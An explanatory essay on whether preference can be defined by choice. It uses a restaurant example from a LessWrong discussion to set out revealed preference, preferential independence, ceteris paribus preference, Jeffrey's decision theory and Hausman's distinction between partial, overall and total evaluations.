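# Defining preference by choice: whole situations, partial outcomes and the restaurant problem

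## What does it mean to say that you prefer what you choose?

A preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers tea to coffee rates tea above coffee, but may like both or dislike both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative evaluations that belong to a particular agent. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy, decision theorists use them to work out what a rational agent should do, and some moral philosophers use them to explain what makes a life go well. Nobody can observe an evaluation, so a long tradition, strongest in economics, ties preference to choice, which can be observed. On this view, to prefer A to B is to take A when you could have had either.

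*How Not to be Stupid* (Psy-Kosh, 2009), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and rationality, gives a compact version of the view. It begins with an easy case. You can choose whether a child dies under torture or leads a happy and healthy life, all else is equal, and choosing requires no sacrifice from you. An ordinary person picks the happy life, and for Psy-Kosh, that is what preferring it means. If you prefer A to B, "you'd give up situation B to gain situation A".

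In the opening post of the *How Not to be Stupid* sequence, Psy-Kosh promised to derive Bayesian decision theory from the maxim that you should not automatically lose when something better is available. On that theory, a rational agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities and takes the act with the best expected result. The definition ties preference to choice because agents lose things by acting, so a ranking that made no difference to action would be useless for the derivation. Psy-Kosh also inferred rankings from choices. If you would pick A over B when pressed, you have ranked A above B. If you would rather let a coin decide, you are indifferent, or close enough to it that the unpleasantness of choosing outweighs the difference.

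One commenter objected that they prefer Italian restaurants to Mexican ones but might still choose a Mexican one "because of the preferences of others". If preferring means choosing, the commenter would then prefer the Mexican restaurant, which they deny.

Another commenter answered that the example shows only an ordering of three evenings, from best to worst:

1. Go to an Italian restaurant with friends.
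2. Go to a Mexican restaurant with friends.
3. Ditch the friends and go to an Italian restaurant alone.

A person could reasonably have this ordering. The friends are set on Mexican food, so the diner can't have the best evening and chooses the better of the two that remain.

Another commenter accepted the ordering but objected to Psy-Kosh's wording of the definition. The diner chose Mexican over Italian, so unless A and B have to be total states of the world, the definition implies that the diner prefers Mexican to Italian. Psy-Kosh had meant total states, and conceded that the post had not made this clear. The intended comparison was between a universe in which the diner chooses Mexican and the friends want Mexican, and one in which the diner chooses Italian and the friends want Mexican.

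The post did contain hints of this. Psy-Kosh mentioned "histories of the entire universe" among the things a person ranks, and allowed that what you want may depend on several variables, so that you want one thing on one occasion and another on the next. But the definition itself was about "situations", and in ordinary speech eating at a Mexican restaurant is a situation. Two terms distinguish the two readings. A *total state* is a description of the world that includes everything the chooser cares about, which here means the cuisine, the company and what the friends wanted. A *partial outcome* is a single feature of a total state, such as which restaurant you eat in.

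All three features are needed, as a comparison of the two replies brings out. The list of three evenings varies the cuisine and the company. Psy-Kosh's pair holds fixed what the friends want, which the list leaves out. "Italian with friends" might therefore be an evening on which everyone fancied pasta, or one on which the diner talked the others out of Mexican and they sulked through the meal. A considerate diner could easily put the pasta evening first and the sulking evening below Mexican. So the commenter's list, although it answers the objection, does not yet rank total states. (Elsewhere in the thread one reader worried about roller coasters that a nervous person comes to prefer only after riding them, and another doubted that people with limited minds ever rank complete states at all.)

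### Relations, menus and choice functions

The dispute is easier to follow with five definitions from the formal theory of choice.

For mutually exclusive alternatives x and y, x ≽ y means that the chooser finds x at least as good as y. Economists usually call ≽ a *preference relation* if it is complete (for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). The chooser strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and is indifferent if both hold. The commenter's list, Italian with friends ≻ Mexican with friends ≻ Italian alone, is a small preference relation. By transitivity, Italian with friends ≻ Italian alone.

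The usual argument for transitivity depends on the link between preference and choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start over. The example assumes that some further sum is always worth paying, however much she has already paid. Psy-Kosh dismissed circular preferences on the same ground. But the dealer can take her money this way only if she acts on her rankings. If she preferred C to A but would not give up A to get C, she would keep her money, so anyone who uses this argument has already accepted something like Psy-Kosh's definition.

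Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, is harder to defend. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. If she is forced to choose, she will, and by Psy-Kosh's test she then has a ranking. But her choice may not reflect an evaluation she held before she was forced to make it. Psy-Kosh first argued that an agent who cannot compare some states will lose out, but withdrew the argument after commenters found flaws in it and assumed comparability instead.

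A *menu* is the set of options open to a chooser on one occasion. If the friends insist on Mexican, the diner's menu is {Mexican with friends, Italian alone}. If they will eat anything, it also includes Italian with friends.

A *choice function*, c, assigns to every menu the options on it that the chooser would be content to take, and there is always at least one. For the diner, c({Mexican with friends, Italian alone}) = {Mexican with friends}. If Italian with friends is added to the menu, the value of c is {Italian with friends} instead.

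A choice function defines a *revealed preference*, in which x ranks at least as high as y if the chooser takes x from some menu that also contains y. The diner took Mexican with friends when Italian alone was possible, so this one dinner reveals that Mexican with friends ranks at least as high as Italian alone. It doesn't reveal how Italian with friends compares with Mexican with friends, because Italian with friends was not on the menu. The top line of the commenter's list, which expresses the taste for Italian food, is based on what the diner said.

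The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is a consistency rule. Ties aside, if you choose x when y is available, you never choose y when x is available. A diner breaks this rule by choosing Mexican with friends over Italian alone from the two-item menu, then choosing Italian alone from the three-item menu when Mexican with friends is still available.

The axiom matters because of a classical theorem, which Schenone (2024) restates in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*. Choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking under which the chooser always takes the options that nothing else on the menu beats. That ranking is the revealed one. Schenone adds a distinction between two ways in which choices can fall short.

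Suppose a shopper who is offered fruit two at a time chooses apples over everything else, treats bananas and kiwis as equals, and puts dates last. These choices form a valid ranking, but it doesn't account for what happens when all four are offered at once and the shopper is willing to take either apples or dates. In Schenone's example, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, is torn between Korea and each of the two cities, and will go to either Amsterdam or Korea when all three are possible. The pairwise comparisons account for every choice, but they do not form a preference relation, because Korea ties with both cities even though Amsterdam beats Brussels. Saying that you prefer what you choose therefore requires choices to be quite consistent, even when no friends or politeness are involved.

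Suppose an observer records only the cuisine the diner chooses. On Tuesday the diner eats alone and picks Italian; on Friday the diner goes out with friends and picks Mexican. The recorded menu is {Italian, Mexican} both times, but the choice has changed, which violates the weak axiom. It would also be wrong to pool the two evenings and conclude that the diner is indifferent between the cuisines.

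If the observer records total states instead, Tuesday's menu contains an Italian meal alone and a Mexican meal alone, both on a night when nobody was waiting. Friday's contains a Mexican meal with friends and an Italian meal after walking out on them. The two menus have no member in common, and the axiom restricts only choices from menus that share at least two, so the inconsistency disappears. This solution is rather too easy, since an observer who describes options finely enough can make any two choices compatible.

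### What Samuelson wanted in 1938

The idea that choice might define preference came out of a dispute about pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and that a person who preferred X to Y did so because X gave them more of it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto pointed out that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and tried to remove measured utility from economics altogether, but they still treated preferences in the ordinary sense, as evaluations in the consumer's mind.

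In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His theory would define preference by choice alone. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the bundle they bought, and the economist need only check that later purchases do not contradict it. The theory requires no introspection, and anyone who has the prices, incomes and purchases can test it.

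According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and he may later have changed his mind. Economists still use a more modest version of his approach, in which they derive rankings from observed choices and test whether people's choices obey the axioms. Some still take the radical view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice.

Psy-Kosh and Samuelson apply the same formula to different things. Psy-Kosh's theory is about what an ideal agent *would* choose among whole histories of the world, while Samuelson's is about the quantities of goods a consumer *did* buy, and goods are partial outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, it is difficult to treat bundles of goods as the things people rank, because whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.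 The restaurant problem is similar, since a bill for two tacos doesn't show who else was at the table or where they had wanted to go.

### Three claims in one definition

The LessWrong thread ran together three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

Choice between total states determines preference between them. If you would choose one complete evening over another, with everything you care about included in both, you prefer the first.

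(b) Your preferences between total states determine your preferences between partial outcomes. For example, your ranking of complete evenings determines whether you prefer Italian food to Mexican.

(c) An observed choice of a partial outcome shows a preference for it. If you walk into the Mexican restaurant when you could have walked into the Italian one, you prefer Mexican.

The restaurant case refutes (c), which is a claim about all choosers, because the diner walks into the Mexican restaurant but prefers Italian food. The case doesn't refute the weaker claim that walking in is some evidence of a taste for Mexican food. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people eat where their friends want to eat.

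Claim (a) still holds, and Psy-Kosh's appeal to total states is a sound defence of it. The diner could have Mexican with friends or Italian alone, chose Mexican with friends, and does rank it higher. The defence has a drawback, though. Much of the attraction of defining preference by choice was that an onlooker could see what people prefer, but an onlooker usually sees only somebody going into a restaurant, not the whole situations they chose between.

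The case counts against (b) as it stands, though it does not refute every version of it. Italian food is both first and last on the commenter's list. It ranks above Mexican when both evenings are with friends, but below Mexican among the evenings that were actually available. Whether "I prefer Italian" is true therefore depends on which evenings are compared, and the ranking cannot settle that without a rule for comparing them. The commenter presumably had a natural rule in mind, since a follow-up comment gave "ceteris paribus I prefer Italian food to Mexican" (that is, with all else equal) as an example of a "pure" preference. But only one pair on the list, Italian with friends and Mexican with friends, keeps even the company the same. The list doesn't include Mexican alone, so it leaves open whether this diner would still choose Italian when eating alone.

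## When does a ranking of whole situations contain a ranking of their parts?

The commenter's list leaves out one evening, eating Mexican food alone. Where the diner ranks that evening determines whether they have one ranking of cuisines or a different one for each kind of company.

We can write each evening as a pair (x, y), where x is the cuisine and y is the setting, meaning everything else about the evening that the diner cares about. For now, the setting is just the company. The diner's ranking ≽ compares pairs, but if we fix a setting y, we get a ranking of cuisines in which x₁ ranks at least as high as x₂ if (x₁, y) ≽ (x₂, y). This is the diner's *conditional preference* at y, and it can differ from one setting to another.

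If they do all agree, cuisine is *preferentially independent* of the setting. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define independence by a condition on every pair of cuisines x₁ and x₂ and every pair of settings y₁ and y₂:

(x₁, y₁) ≽ (x₂, y₁) if and only if (x₁, y₂) ≽ (x₂, y₂).

A ranking of cuisines is *setting-free* if it matches the conditional preference at every setting. Such a ranking exists exactly when independence holds. If there is one, then (x₁, y₁) ≽ (x₂, y₁) holds exactly when it ranks x₁ at least as high as x₂, and the same is true of (x₁, y₂) ≽ (x₂, y₂). The two comparisons therefore always agree, as independence requires. Conversely, if independence holds, the conditional preference at any one setting matches the conditional preference at every other setting, so it is setting-free. It is also complete and transitive, because the ranking of whole evenings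 is.

The claim that preferences between total states determine preferences between partial outcomes is therefore only partly right. A ranking of evenings always determines a conditional preference between cuisines in each setting, but it determines a single ranking of cuisines only if those conditional preferences are the same in every setting.

### A diner who cares about food and company

Suppose the diner gives Italian food 3 points, Mexican food 2, company 5 and eating alone 0, and values an evening by adding up the points.

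| Table one | With friends | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8 | 3 |
| Mexican | 7 | 2 |

Italian scores one point higher than Mexican in each column, so the diner ranks Italian above Mexican regardless of setting. But the friends insist on Mexican, so the only options are Mexican with friends (7) and Italian alone (3), and the diner chooses Mexican. This choice is consistent with preferring Italian food in any company, because changing the food here also changes the company.

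Table one lists the evenings in the commenter's order, with Mexican alone at the bottom. Another diner might rank the commenter's three evenings the same way but put Mexican alone above Italian alone, perhaps because a big Italian meal is dismal without someone to share it. This diner would prefer Italian in company but Mexican when alone, and so would have no ranking of the two cuisines that holds in both settings.

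Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone who always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. From best to worst, the meals are fish soup with white, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. White wine comes with both the best meal and the worst. The preference between soups is independent of the wine, but the preference between wines depends on the soup, so this person has a preference about soup as such but none about wine as such.

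Even when both features are independent, their separate rankings may not determine a choice. Suppose, as Boutilier and colleagues do, that you prefer a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, whatever the other feature is. Then a₁b₁ is the best combination and a₂b₂ the worst. If a₁b₁ is impossible, you have to compare a₁b₂ with a₂b₁, and you can't tell from the separate rankings which is better. The diner has this problem when choosing between Italian alone and Mexican with friends. If company were worth half a point instead of 5, the diner would still prefer Italian to Mexican and company to solitude, but would choose Italian alone (3) over Mexican with friends (2.5).

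If the points for food and company are added, the diner follows the friends whenever company is worth more than the amount by which Italian food outscores Mexican. An onlooker who sees the diner go into the Mexican restaurant can infer that company is worth more than this difference, but not that the diner prefers Italian food, since a diner who loved Mexican food would have gone in too.

### A diner who cares what the friends want

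Table two uses Psy-Kosh's variables instead, the cuisine the diner chooses and the cuisine the friends want.

| Table two | Friends want Italian | Friends want Mexican |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8 | 3 |
| Mexican | 4 | 7 |

Italian ranks higher in the left-hand column and Mexican in the right, so independence fails and no single ranking of cuisines holds in every setting. On the night in question the friends want Mexican, so the diner faces the same choice between a 7 and a 3 as in table one, and again chooses Mexican.

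The restaurant story fits both tables. In each, the best evening includes Italian food, and the diner might well say "I prefer Italian" but ends up eating Mexican. In table one, but not in the other, the remark describes a ranking of cuisines that holds at every setting.

The two tables could describe the same person. Suppose the diner of table one, who cares only about food and company, has friends who never go to an Italian place when they want Mexican, but who come along to a Mexican place two times in five when they want Italian. Sorting the evenings by what the friends want then gives the numbers in table two. If they want Italian, choosing Italian gives 8, and choosing Mexican gives 2 for the food plus a 0.4 chance of 5 for company, which is worth 4 on average. If they want Mexican, choosing Italian means eating alone, for 3, and choosing Mexican gives 7. The diner's tastes haven't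 changed, but independence no longer holds because the features that make up the setting are different.

So whether independence holds depends on both the ranking and how situations are divided into features. We have to decide what else an evening consists of before we can ask whether a person "really" prefers Italian. The list of features could be long, and might even include what else was on the menu. A further choice, which the actual evening did not offer, would help to tell the possible diners apart. If the friends wanted Mexican but would happily come to the Italian place, someone who cared only about food and company would choose Italian, for 8 points over 7, while someone who cared about giving the friends what they wanted might still choose Mexican.

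People without a setting-free ranking can still describe their preferences briefly. Boutilier and colleagues wanted software to find out what users like without making them rank every combination of features, which is impractical when even ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations. In their method, the CP-net, users say which other features affect their ranking of each feature, then give a ranking for each combination of those other features. In table two, the friends' wish affects the ranking of cuisines, so two entries are enough: Italian if they want Italian, Mexican if they want Mexican. Sometimes a ranking depends on how several features combine. In one of their examples, a person wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they don't, so the jacket's colour alone doesn't determine which shirt the person prefers.

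A person can also gain or lose independence over time. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a smoker who at first has a setting-free ranking, with smoking above not smoking. She also wants a healthy life without friends nagging her, and comes to think that this matters more. Her ranking then depends on the setting, because she prefers not to smoke if she can have that life and to smoke if she can't. After months without cigarettes, the craving turns into aversion and her ranking is setting-free again, but with not smoking on top.

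### All else being equal

In conversation, people leave most of this out. They say they prefer Italian, and if someone objects, they add "all else being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2001) recalls telling his wife, while they were choosing a living room table, that a round one was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table was better than any square one.

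The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built this idea into his logic of preference in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists his five principles. The last, which he called amplification, is preferential independence stated for sentences. Under it, you prefer p to q only if, for any further fact r, you prefer p to q both when r is true and when r is false. Let p be "I eat Italian", q "I eat Mexican" and r "my friends are with me". Table one satisfies amplification, since 8 is greater than 7 and 3 is greater than 2. Table two fails it when r is "my friends want Mexican".

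Von Wright gave rules for manipulating formulas but said little about what made them true. In *Everything Else Being Equal* (2008), Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy supplied a semantics, an account of the situations in which a formula holds. They explain von Wright with the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, with or without boots, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The boots correspond to the friends in table one. To handle such cases, van Benthem, Girard and Roy choose a set of facts to hold equal, sort all possible states into classes that agree on those facts, and compare states only within a class. A person prefers the raincoat, all else equal, if they prefer every raincoat state to every umbrella state in the same class.

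For the diner, the classes are evenings with friends and evenings alone. The choice between Mexican with friends and Italian alone crosses classes, so it doesn't count under the definition. The commenter could therefore choose Mexican with friends any number of times and still prefer Italian ceteris paribus. Those dinners can't confirm the preference either, since only a choice between cuisines in the same company could do that directly.

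If you drop the classes, you need another rule for getting from evenings to cuisines, and logicians have several. The strictest of these requires every Italian evening to beat every Mexican one, which neither table satisfies, because an Italian evening can be worth only 3 and a Mexican one 7. A laxer rule requires only that for each Mexican evening there is a better Italian one. Both tables meet that condition, because the best evening in each is an Italian one worth 8, and neither meets the reverse condition. So even the diner of table two prefers Italian in the sense that the best Italian evening beats the best Mexican one. But the best Italian evening may be unavailable. The encyclopedia's entry on preference logic gives the example of someone who prefers fish to meat and meat to vegetarian food, but is in a steakhouse that serves only steak and salad. There, this person prefers steak.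 Similarly, the diner prefers Mexican if you compare only the best evenings that the friends will allow.

It is unclear how much "all else" covers in the phrase "all else being equal". A man who generally prefers red wine to white will take the white if someone has poisoned only the red. If von Wright's r can be any fact, it can be "only the red is poisoned", and then the man does not count as preferring red. Hardly any everyday preference would pass this test. Van Benthem and colleagues avoid this by letting the modeller say which facts to hold equal. They also distinguish a second reading, "all else being normal", which does not cover unusual cases. Someone who prefers red wine except with fish prefers red on the normal reading, if meals without fish count as normal, but not on the equal reading, if the dish is among the facts held equal. On the normal reading, the diner of table two might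 truthfully claim to prefer Italian, provided that the friends usually want Italian too.

### Averaging over the ways an evening could go

Normality treats a setting as either relevant or not. Probabilities are more flexible, since a setting can count for a lot or a little depending on how likely it is. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of this kind in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In Jeffrey's theory people rank propositions, such as "I eat Italian tonight". The value of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each world is if the proposition is true:

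U(A) = Σ P(w | A) · U(w).

Equivalently, if A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

On this view, a total state is a proposition true in one world, and a partial outcome is a proposition true in many. The same formula assigns a value to both, so they do not need separate theories.

In table one, suppose that choosing Mexican guarantees company, while choosing Italian leaves a 0.1 chance that the friends come along. Mexican is then worth 7, and Italian is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5. The diner therefore prefers Mexican on Jeffrey's definition but Italian on the ceteris paribus definition.

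The two definitions disagree because the diner's choice affects the chance of company. If that chance were k whatever the diner chose, Italian would be worth 3 + 5k and Mexican 2 + 5k, so Italian would be better by one point on either definition. More generally, if one option is better at every setting and the probabilities of the settings do not depend on which option you take, its average must be higher. If the probabilities do depend on the option, its average can be lower. In table one, Italian is worth more than Mexican only if the friends are more than 80 per cent likely to follow the diner to the Italian restaurant, since 3 + 5k exceeds Mexican's 7 only when k is above 0.8.

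This explains why the diner can't conclude that Italian is the better choice just because it is better whether or not the friends are there. Choosing Italian makes the friends' absence much more likely. Decision theorists call this kind of argument dominance reasoning, and Jeffrey's opening chapter has a section entitled "Dominance, and a Fallacy".

Jeffrey's definition also needs more information than a ranking provides. In *How Not to be Stupid*, Psy-Kosh gives better outcomes higher numbers, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. That is enough for the ceteris paribus definition but not for Jeffrey's, which uses averages. If the 8, 7, 3 and 2 of table one become 100, 4, 3 and 2, the order of the evenings stays the same, but Italian is now worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7 and Mexican only 4. To use averages, you have to know how much better one evening is than another.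 The usual way to find out is to see which gambles a person will accept, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

In table two, the ceteris paribus definition gives no ranking of cuisines, but Jeffrey's always gives one. Let q be the probability that the friends want Mexican, and suppose it is independent of the diner's choice. Italian is then worth 8 − 5q and Mexican 4 + 3q. The diner prefers Italian when q is below 0.5 and Mexican when q is above 0.5; at 0.5, both are worth 5.5. A text message from the friends can therefore reverse the diner's preference between cuisines without changing anyone's tastes. The encyclopedia's entry on preference logic has a similar case from Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, in which someone wants a plate of sushi until they learn the fish is old.

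P(w | A) is the probability of w given that A is true, so U(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Suppose the diner nearly always goes along with the friends. Then "I eat Italian tonight" is a strong sign that the friends want Italian, and "I eat Mexican tonight" is a strong sign that they want Mexican. If each sign is right nine times in ten, Italian is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 and Mexican is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. Before the diner knows what the friends want, news of an Italian dinner would therefore be more welcome. Once the diner knows that they want Mexican, Italian is worth 3 and Mexican is worth 7.

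Which definition to use depends on what you want a preference between cuisines to explain. Jeffrey's is closer to choice. Under his definition, the diner of table one prefers Mexican, given the facts about the friends, and the diner does choose Mexican. Anyone who wants to keep defining preference by choice, even for partial outcomes, could adopt it. But the commenter's complaint was that choosing the Mexican restaurant did not amount to preferring it. The ceteris paribus definition is consistent with that complaint and explains what the diner would order in the same company with a free choice, but it can't be used to predict which restaurant the diner will go to tonight.

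### How big is a whole situation?

So far the entries in the tables have stood for whole situations, but "Mexican with friends" doesn't fully describe one. It leaves open whether the food will be bad that night and whether two of the friends will quarrel. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences range over complete states, though no one has ever described a complete state in full.

The American statistician Leonard Savage discussed the problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted the grand world, which contains every distinction that could matter to a person, with the *small worlds* that people use to make decisions. A single state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand world, so an outcome that looks definite in the small world is really a gamble. The 7 for Mexican with friends, for example, is a summary of good evenings and bad ones. Savage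 wanted a small world to lead to the same decisions as a more detailed one would. He did not think there was a general rule for choosing such a small world, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

Preferences can be independent under a coarse description of the situation but not under a finer one. Suppose the friends come along in any case and are equally likely to have wanted Italian or Mexican. If they wanted Italian, Italian is worth 10 and Mexican 5. If they wanted Mexican, Italian is worth 6 and Mexican 9. Averaged over both cases, Italian with friends is worth 8 and Mexican with friends 7, as in table one. Someone who looked only at food and company would find a steady preference for Italian and miss that it reverses when the friends wanted Mexican.

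In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson derived preferences between partial outcomes from a ranking of alternatives that are complete only for the purpose at hand, rather than a ranking of complete worlds. If one alternative settles a question, all the others must settle it too. For example, if the description of one evening mentions the friends' wishes, every description must. The descriptions can leave out the quarrel and the kitchen, as long as all of them do.

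Next, a rule that Hansson calls a representation function selects the pairs of alternatives used to compare p with q. p counts as at least as good as q if the p-alternative is at least as good as the q-alternative in every selected pair. In table one, selecting pairs of evenings with the same company yields a preference for Italian, while selecting only the pair on the actual menu, Italian alone and Mexican with friends, yields a preference for Mexican. The commenter's view and the literal reading of Psy-Kosh's definition can therefore share the same ranking of evenings and differ only in which pairs are compared. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* Hansson suggests basing the selection on similarity, which favours the commenter's view, since two evenings in the same company are more alike than two that differ in both food and company.

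Stuart Armstrong reached a similar idea while trying to assemble a person's many small preferences into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of all possible worlds. In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), he divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background. A partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ means that the world with y⁺ is better than the world with y⁻ for every setting z of the background variables. When Armstrong decides whether to walk or run home, the background includes Sweden's GDP and the Voyager 2 space probe's distance from Earth. These are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since he would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head.

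Restricting the background to a reasonable range protects everyday preferences from cases like the poisoned wine, but it also makes such preferences rather easy to find. The diner has a partial preference for Italian if table two is restricted to nights when the friends want Italian, and for Mexican if it is restricted to the other nights. Armstrong accepts that people's sense of the background is implicit, incomplete and often wrong, so two people could describe the same diner differently without either making a logical error.

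Armstrong soon found a different fault in the definition. It compares only two foreground values, so it could not express the idea that the world is better when more people smile. That idea requires a chain of comparisons, in which three smiling people are better than two and two are better than one. In *Toy model piece #1* (2019), Armstrong therefore let a partial preference order any number of worlds, and gave a recipe for turning the order into numbers. In the simple case, worlds with the same background form a chain, and the recipe spaces the worlds in each chain evenly around zero. A chain of two gets −1 and 1, and a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Armstrong then weights the different partial preferences and adds them up.

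The recipe works on table one. The preference for Italian gives each Italian evening 1 and each Mexican evening −1, whatever the company. On its own, it would lead the diner to choose Italian alone over Mexican with friends. A second partial preference, for company, gives 1 to evenings with friends and −1 to evenings alone. If it has five times the weight of the first, the totals are 6 for Italian with friends, 4 for Mexican with friends, −4 for Italian alone and −6 for Mexican alone. These are the values of table one on another scale (double each value in the table and subtract 10). But neither partial preference contains the weight of 5. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out this gap between separate rankings and a choice that trades one feature off against another.

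One reader found that the recipe's results depend on how finely you divide up worlds. Take a chain of four worlds, A to D, and another of three, X to Z. The top world of the first chain, D, gets 3, and the top world of the second, Z, gets 2. Then add two copies of X to the second chain, each very slightly worse than X because a single atom is in a different position. The chain now has five worlds, so Z gets 4 and ranks above D. Armstrong replied that a single partial preference should represent a single thought, with all its steps equally strong, so a faint preference about atoms should be a separate one with a low weight. That resolves the example if someone can tell which differences are faint before the recipe has assigned any numbers.

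### Parts that do not compare

A commenter on Psy-Kosh's post suggested a way to think about how the two cuisines compare if independence fails and you have no probabilities to average with. The commenter thought preferences over incomplete states might work something like the ordering of games studied by the mathematician John Conway. In these games two players, Left and Right, take turns, and in the standard version a player who can't move loses. You add two games by placing them side by side and letting each player move in either one. Conway's theory orders games by how good they are for Left, but some pairs are neither ordered nor equal, and Conway called these games "confused" with each other. The commenter said that if A and B are confused, there are games C and D such that A + C is better than B + C, but A + D is worse than B + D.

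Strictly, the gloss is wrong, because in Conway's order adding the same game to both sides never changes which is better. It is correct if "better" refers to who wins. When A and B are confused, Left, moving second, wins A + C and loses B + C for some game C, and wins B + D and loses A + D for some game D.

On that reading, the analogy fits table two. A is Italian, B is Mexican, C is friends who want Italian and D is friends who want Mexican. Adding C favours Italian, 8 to 4, and adding D favours Mexican, 7 to 3. Neither cuisine is better until you specify what comes with it. Another commenter gave a more everyday example. You may not know whether you prefer coffee or tea, but still know that you would choose an espresso from Starbucks over a cup of Earl Grey, and the Earl Grey over coffee from a diner where it always tastes of soap.

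This is different from indifference. If the diner were indifferent between two cuisines, any small bonus would make one of them better. But if every Italian meal in table two came with a free dessert worth one point, Italian would rise to 9 and 4 while Mexican stayed at 4 and 7, and which is better would still depend on what the friends want. On Jeffrey's definition, the cuisines do tie when the friends are equally likely to want either, and the dessert makes Italian better.

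The four evenings in table two have a complete order, from 8 down to 3, even though the cuisines have none. Psy-Kosh can therefore assume that a rational agent can compare any two total states without also assuming that the agent has an answer to "Italian or Mexican?".

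## Is a preference the final verdict or one of the things that go into it?

A diner can rank whole evenings by just one feature, such as the food or the company. When the diner says "I prefer Italian", they may be reporting such a ranking, which was one of the things they weighed in deciding where to eat. Someone who replies "but you preferred Mexican, since that's where you went" is using "prefer" for the result of that weighing.

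### Partial, overall and total evaluations

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the first chapter of *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four uses of the word "preference". If Hausman's dog prefers ground beef to dry food, the dog enjoys the beef more. If Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she judged it to be better. "Racial preferences" in hiring give some applicants a better chance, whatever the employer thinks of them. A waiter who asks whether you would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which you'll have. Psy-Kosh's definition is close to the waiter's use.

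Hausman argues that by preferences economists mostly mean judgements that one thing is better than another, which he calls comparative evaluations. A *partial evaluation* compares things by a single consideration. For example, Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds and still favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. A *total evaluation* takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant, so Thatcher would have had to settle the conflict between ideology and politics to reach one.

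Everyday talk usually falls somewhere between the two. When someone says "I'd prefer to stay at home, but I promised to help my sister move", the preference may take account of the weather, the speaker's tiredness and the pleasure of the sister's company. It doesn't include the promise, which overrides it. Hausman calls a ranking like this an *overall evaluation*. In the book's last chapter, *Conclusions*, he counts it as partial too, because it leaves out something that affects what the speaker does.

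Whether the diner prefers the Mexican evening overall depends on why they went along. The 5 points for company in table one could stand for the pleasure of being with the friends or for what the diner thinks they owe the friends.

| Ranking of the two available evenings | Top evening if the diner goes for pleasure | Top evening if the diner goes out of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, by food alone | Italian alone | Italian alone |
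| Overall | Mexican with friends | Italian alone |
| Total | Mexican with friends | Mexican with friends |

Only the everyday sense separates these two diners. The sociable one gets the evening they prefer, while the polite one gives it up.

A total evaluation can still be hasty or foolish. Hausman contrasts "total" with "partial", not with "ill-considered", and allows that parts of a total ranking may rest on a whim.

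### From choice to complete states

Hausman's argument for total evaluations begins with what economists assume about preferences. They list completeness and transitivity as axioms, but they rely on further assumptions when they use preferences to predict what people will do. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, sets out three:

- *Context independence*: preferences do not change from one context to another, or with what else is on offer.
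- *Stability*: preferences stay much the same over the period the economist is studying.
- *Choice determination*: people who know what is available choose whatever they rank highest.

Suppose Jill ranks evenings by how much she would enjoy them, but spends a duller evening keeping a promise. She didn't choose the evening she ranked highest, so this ranking does not determine her choice. A ranking that determines choice must be total, which in Jill's case means that it takes into account the promise and anything else that sways her. Only her beliefs about what she can choose and the constraints on what she actually can choose stay outside it.

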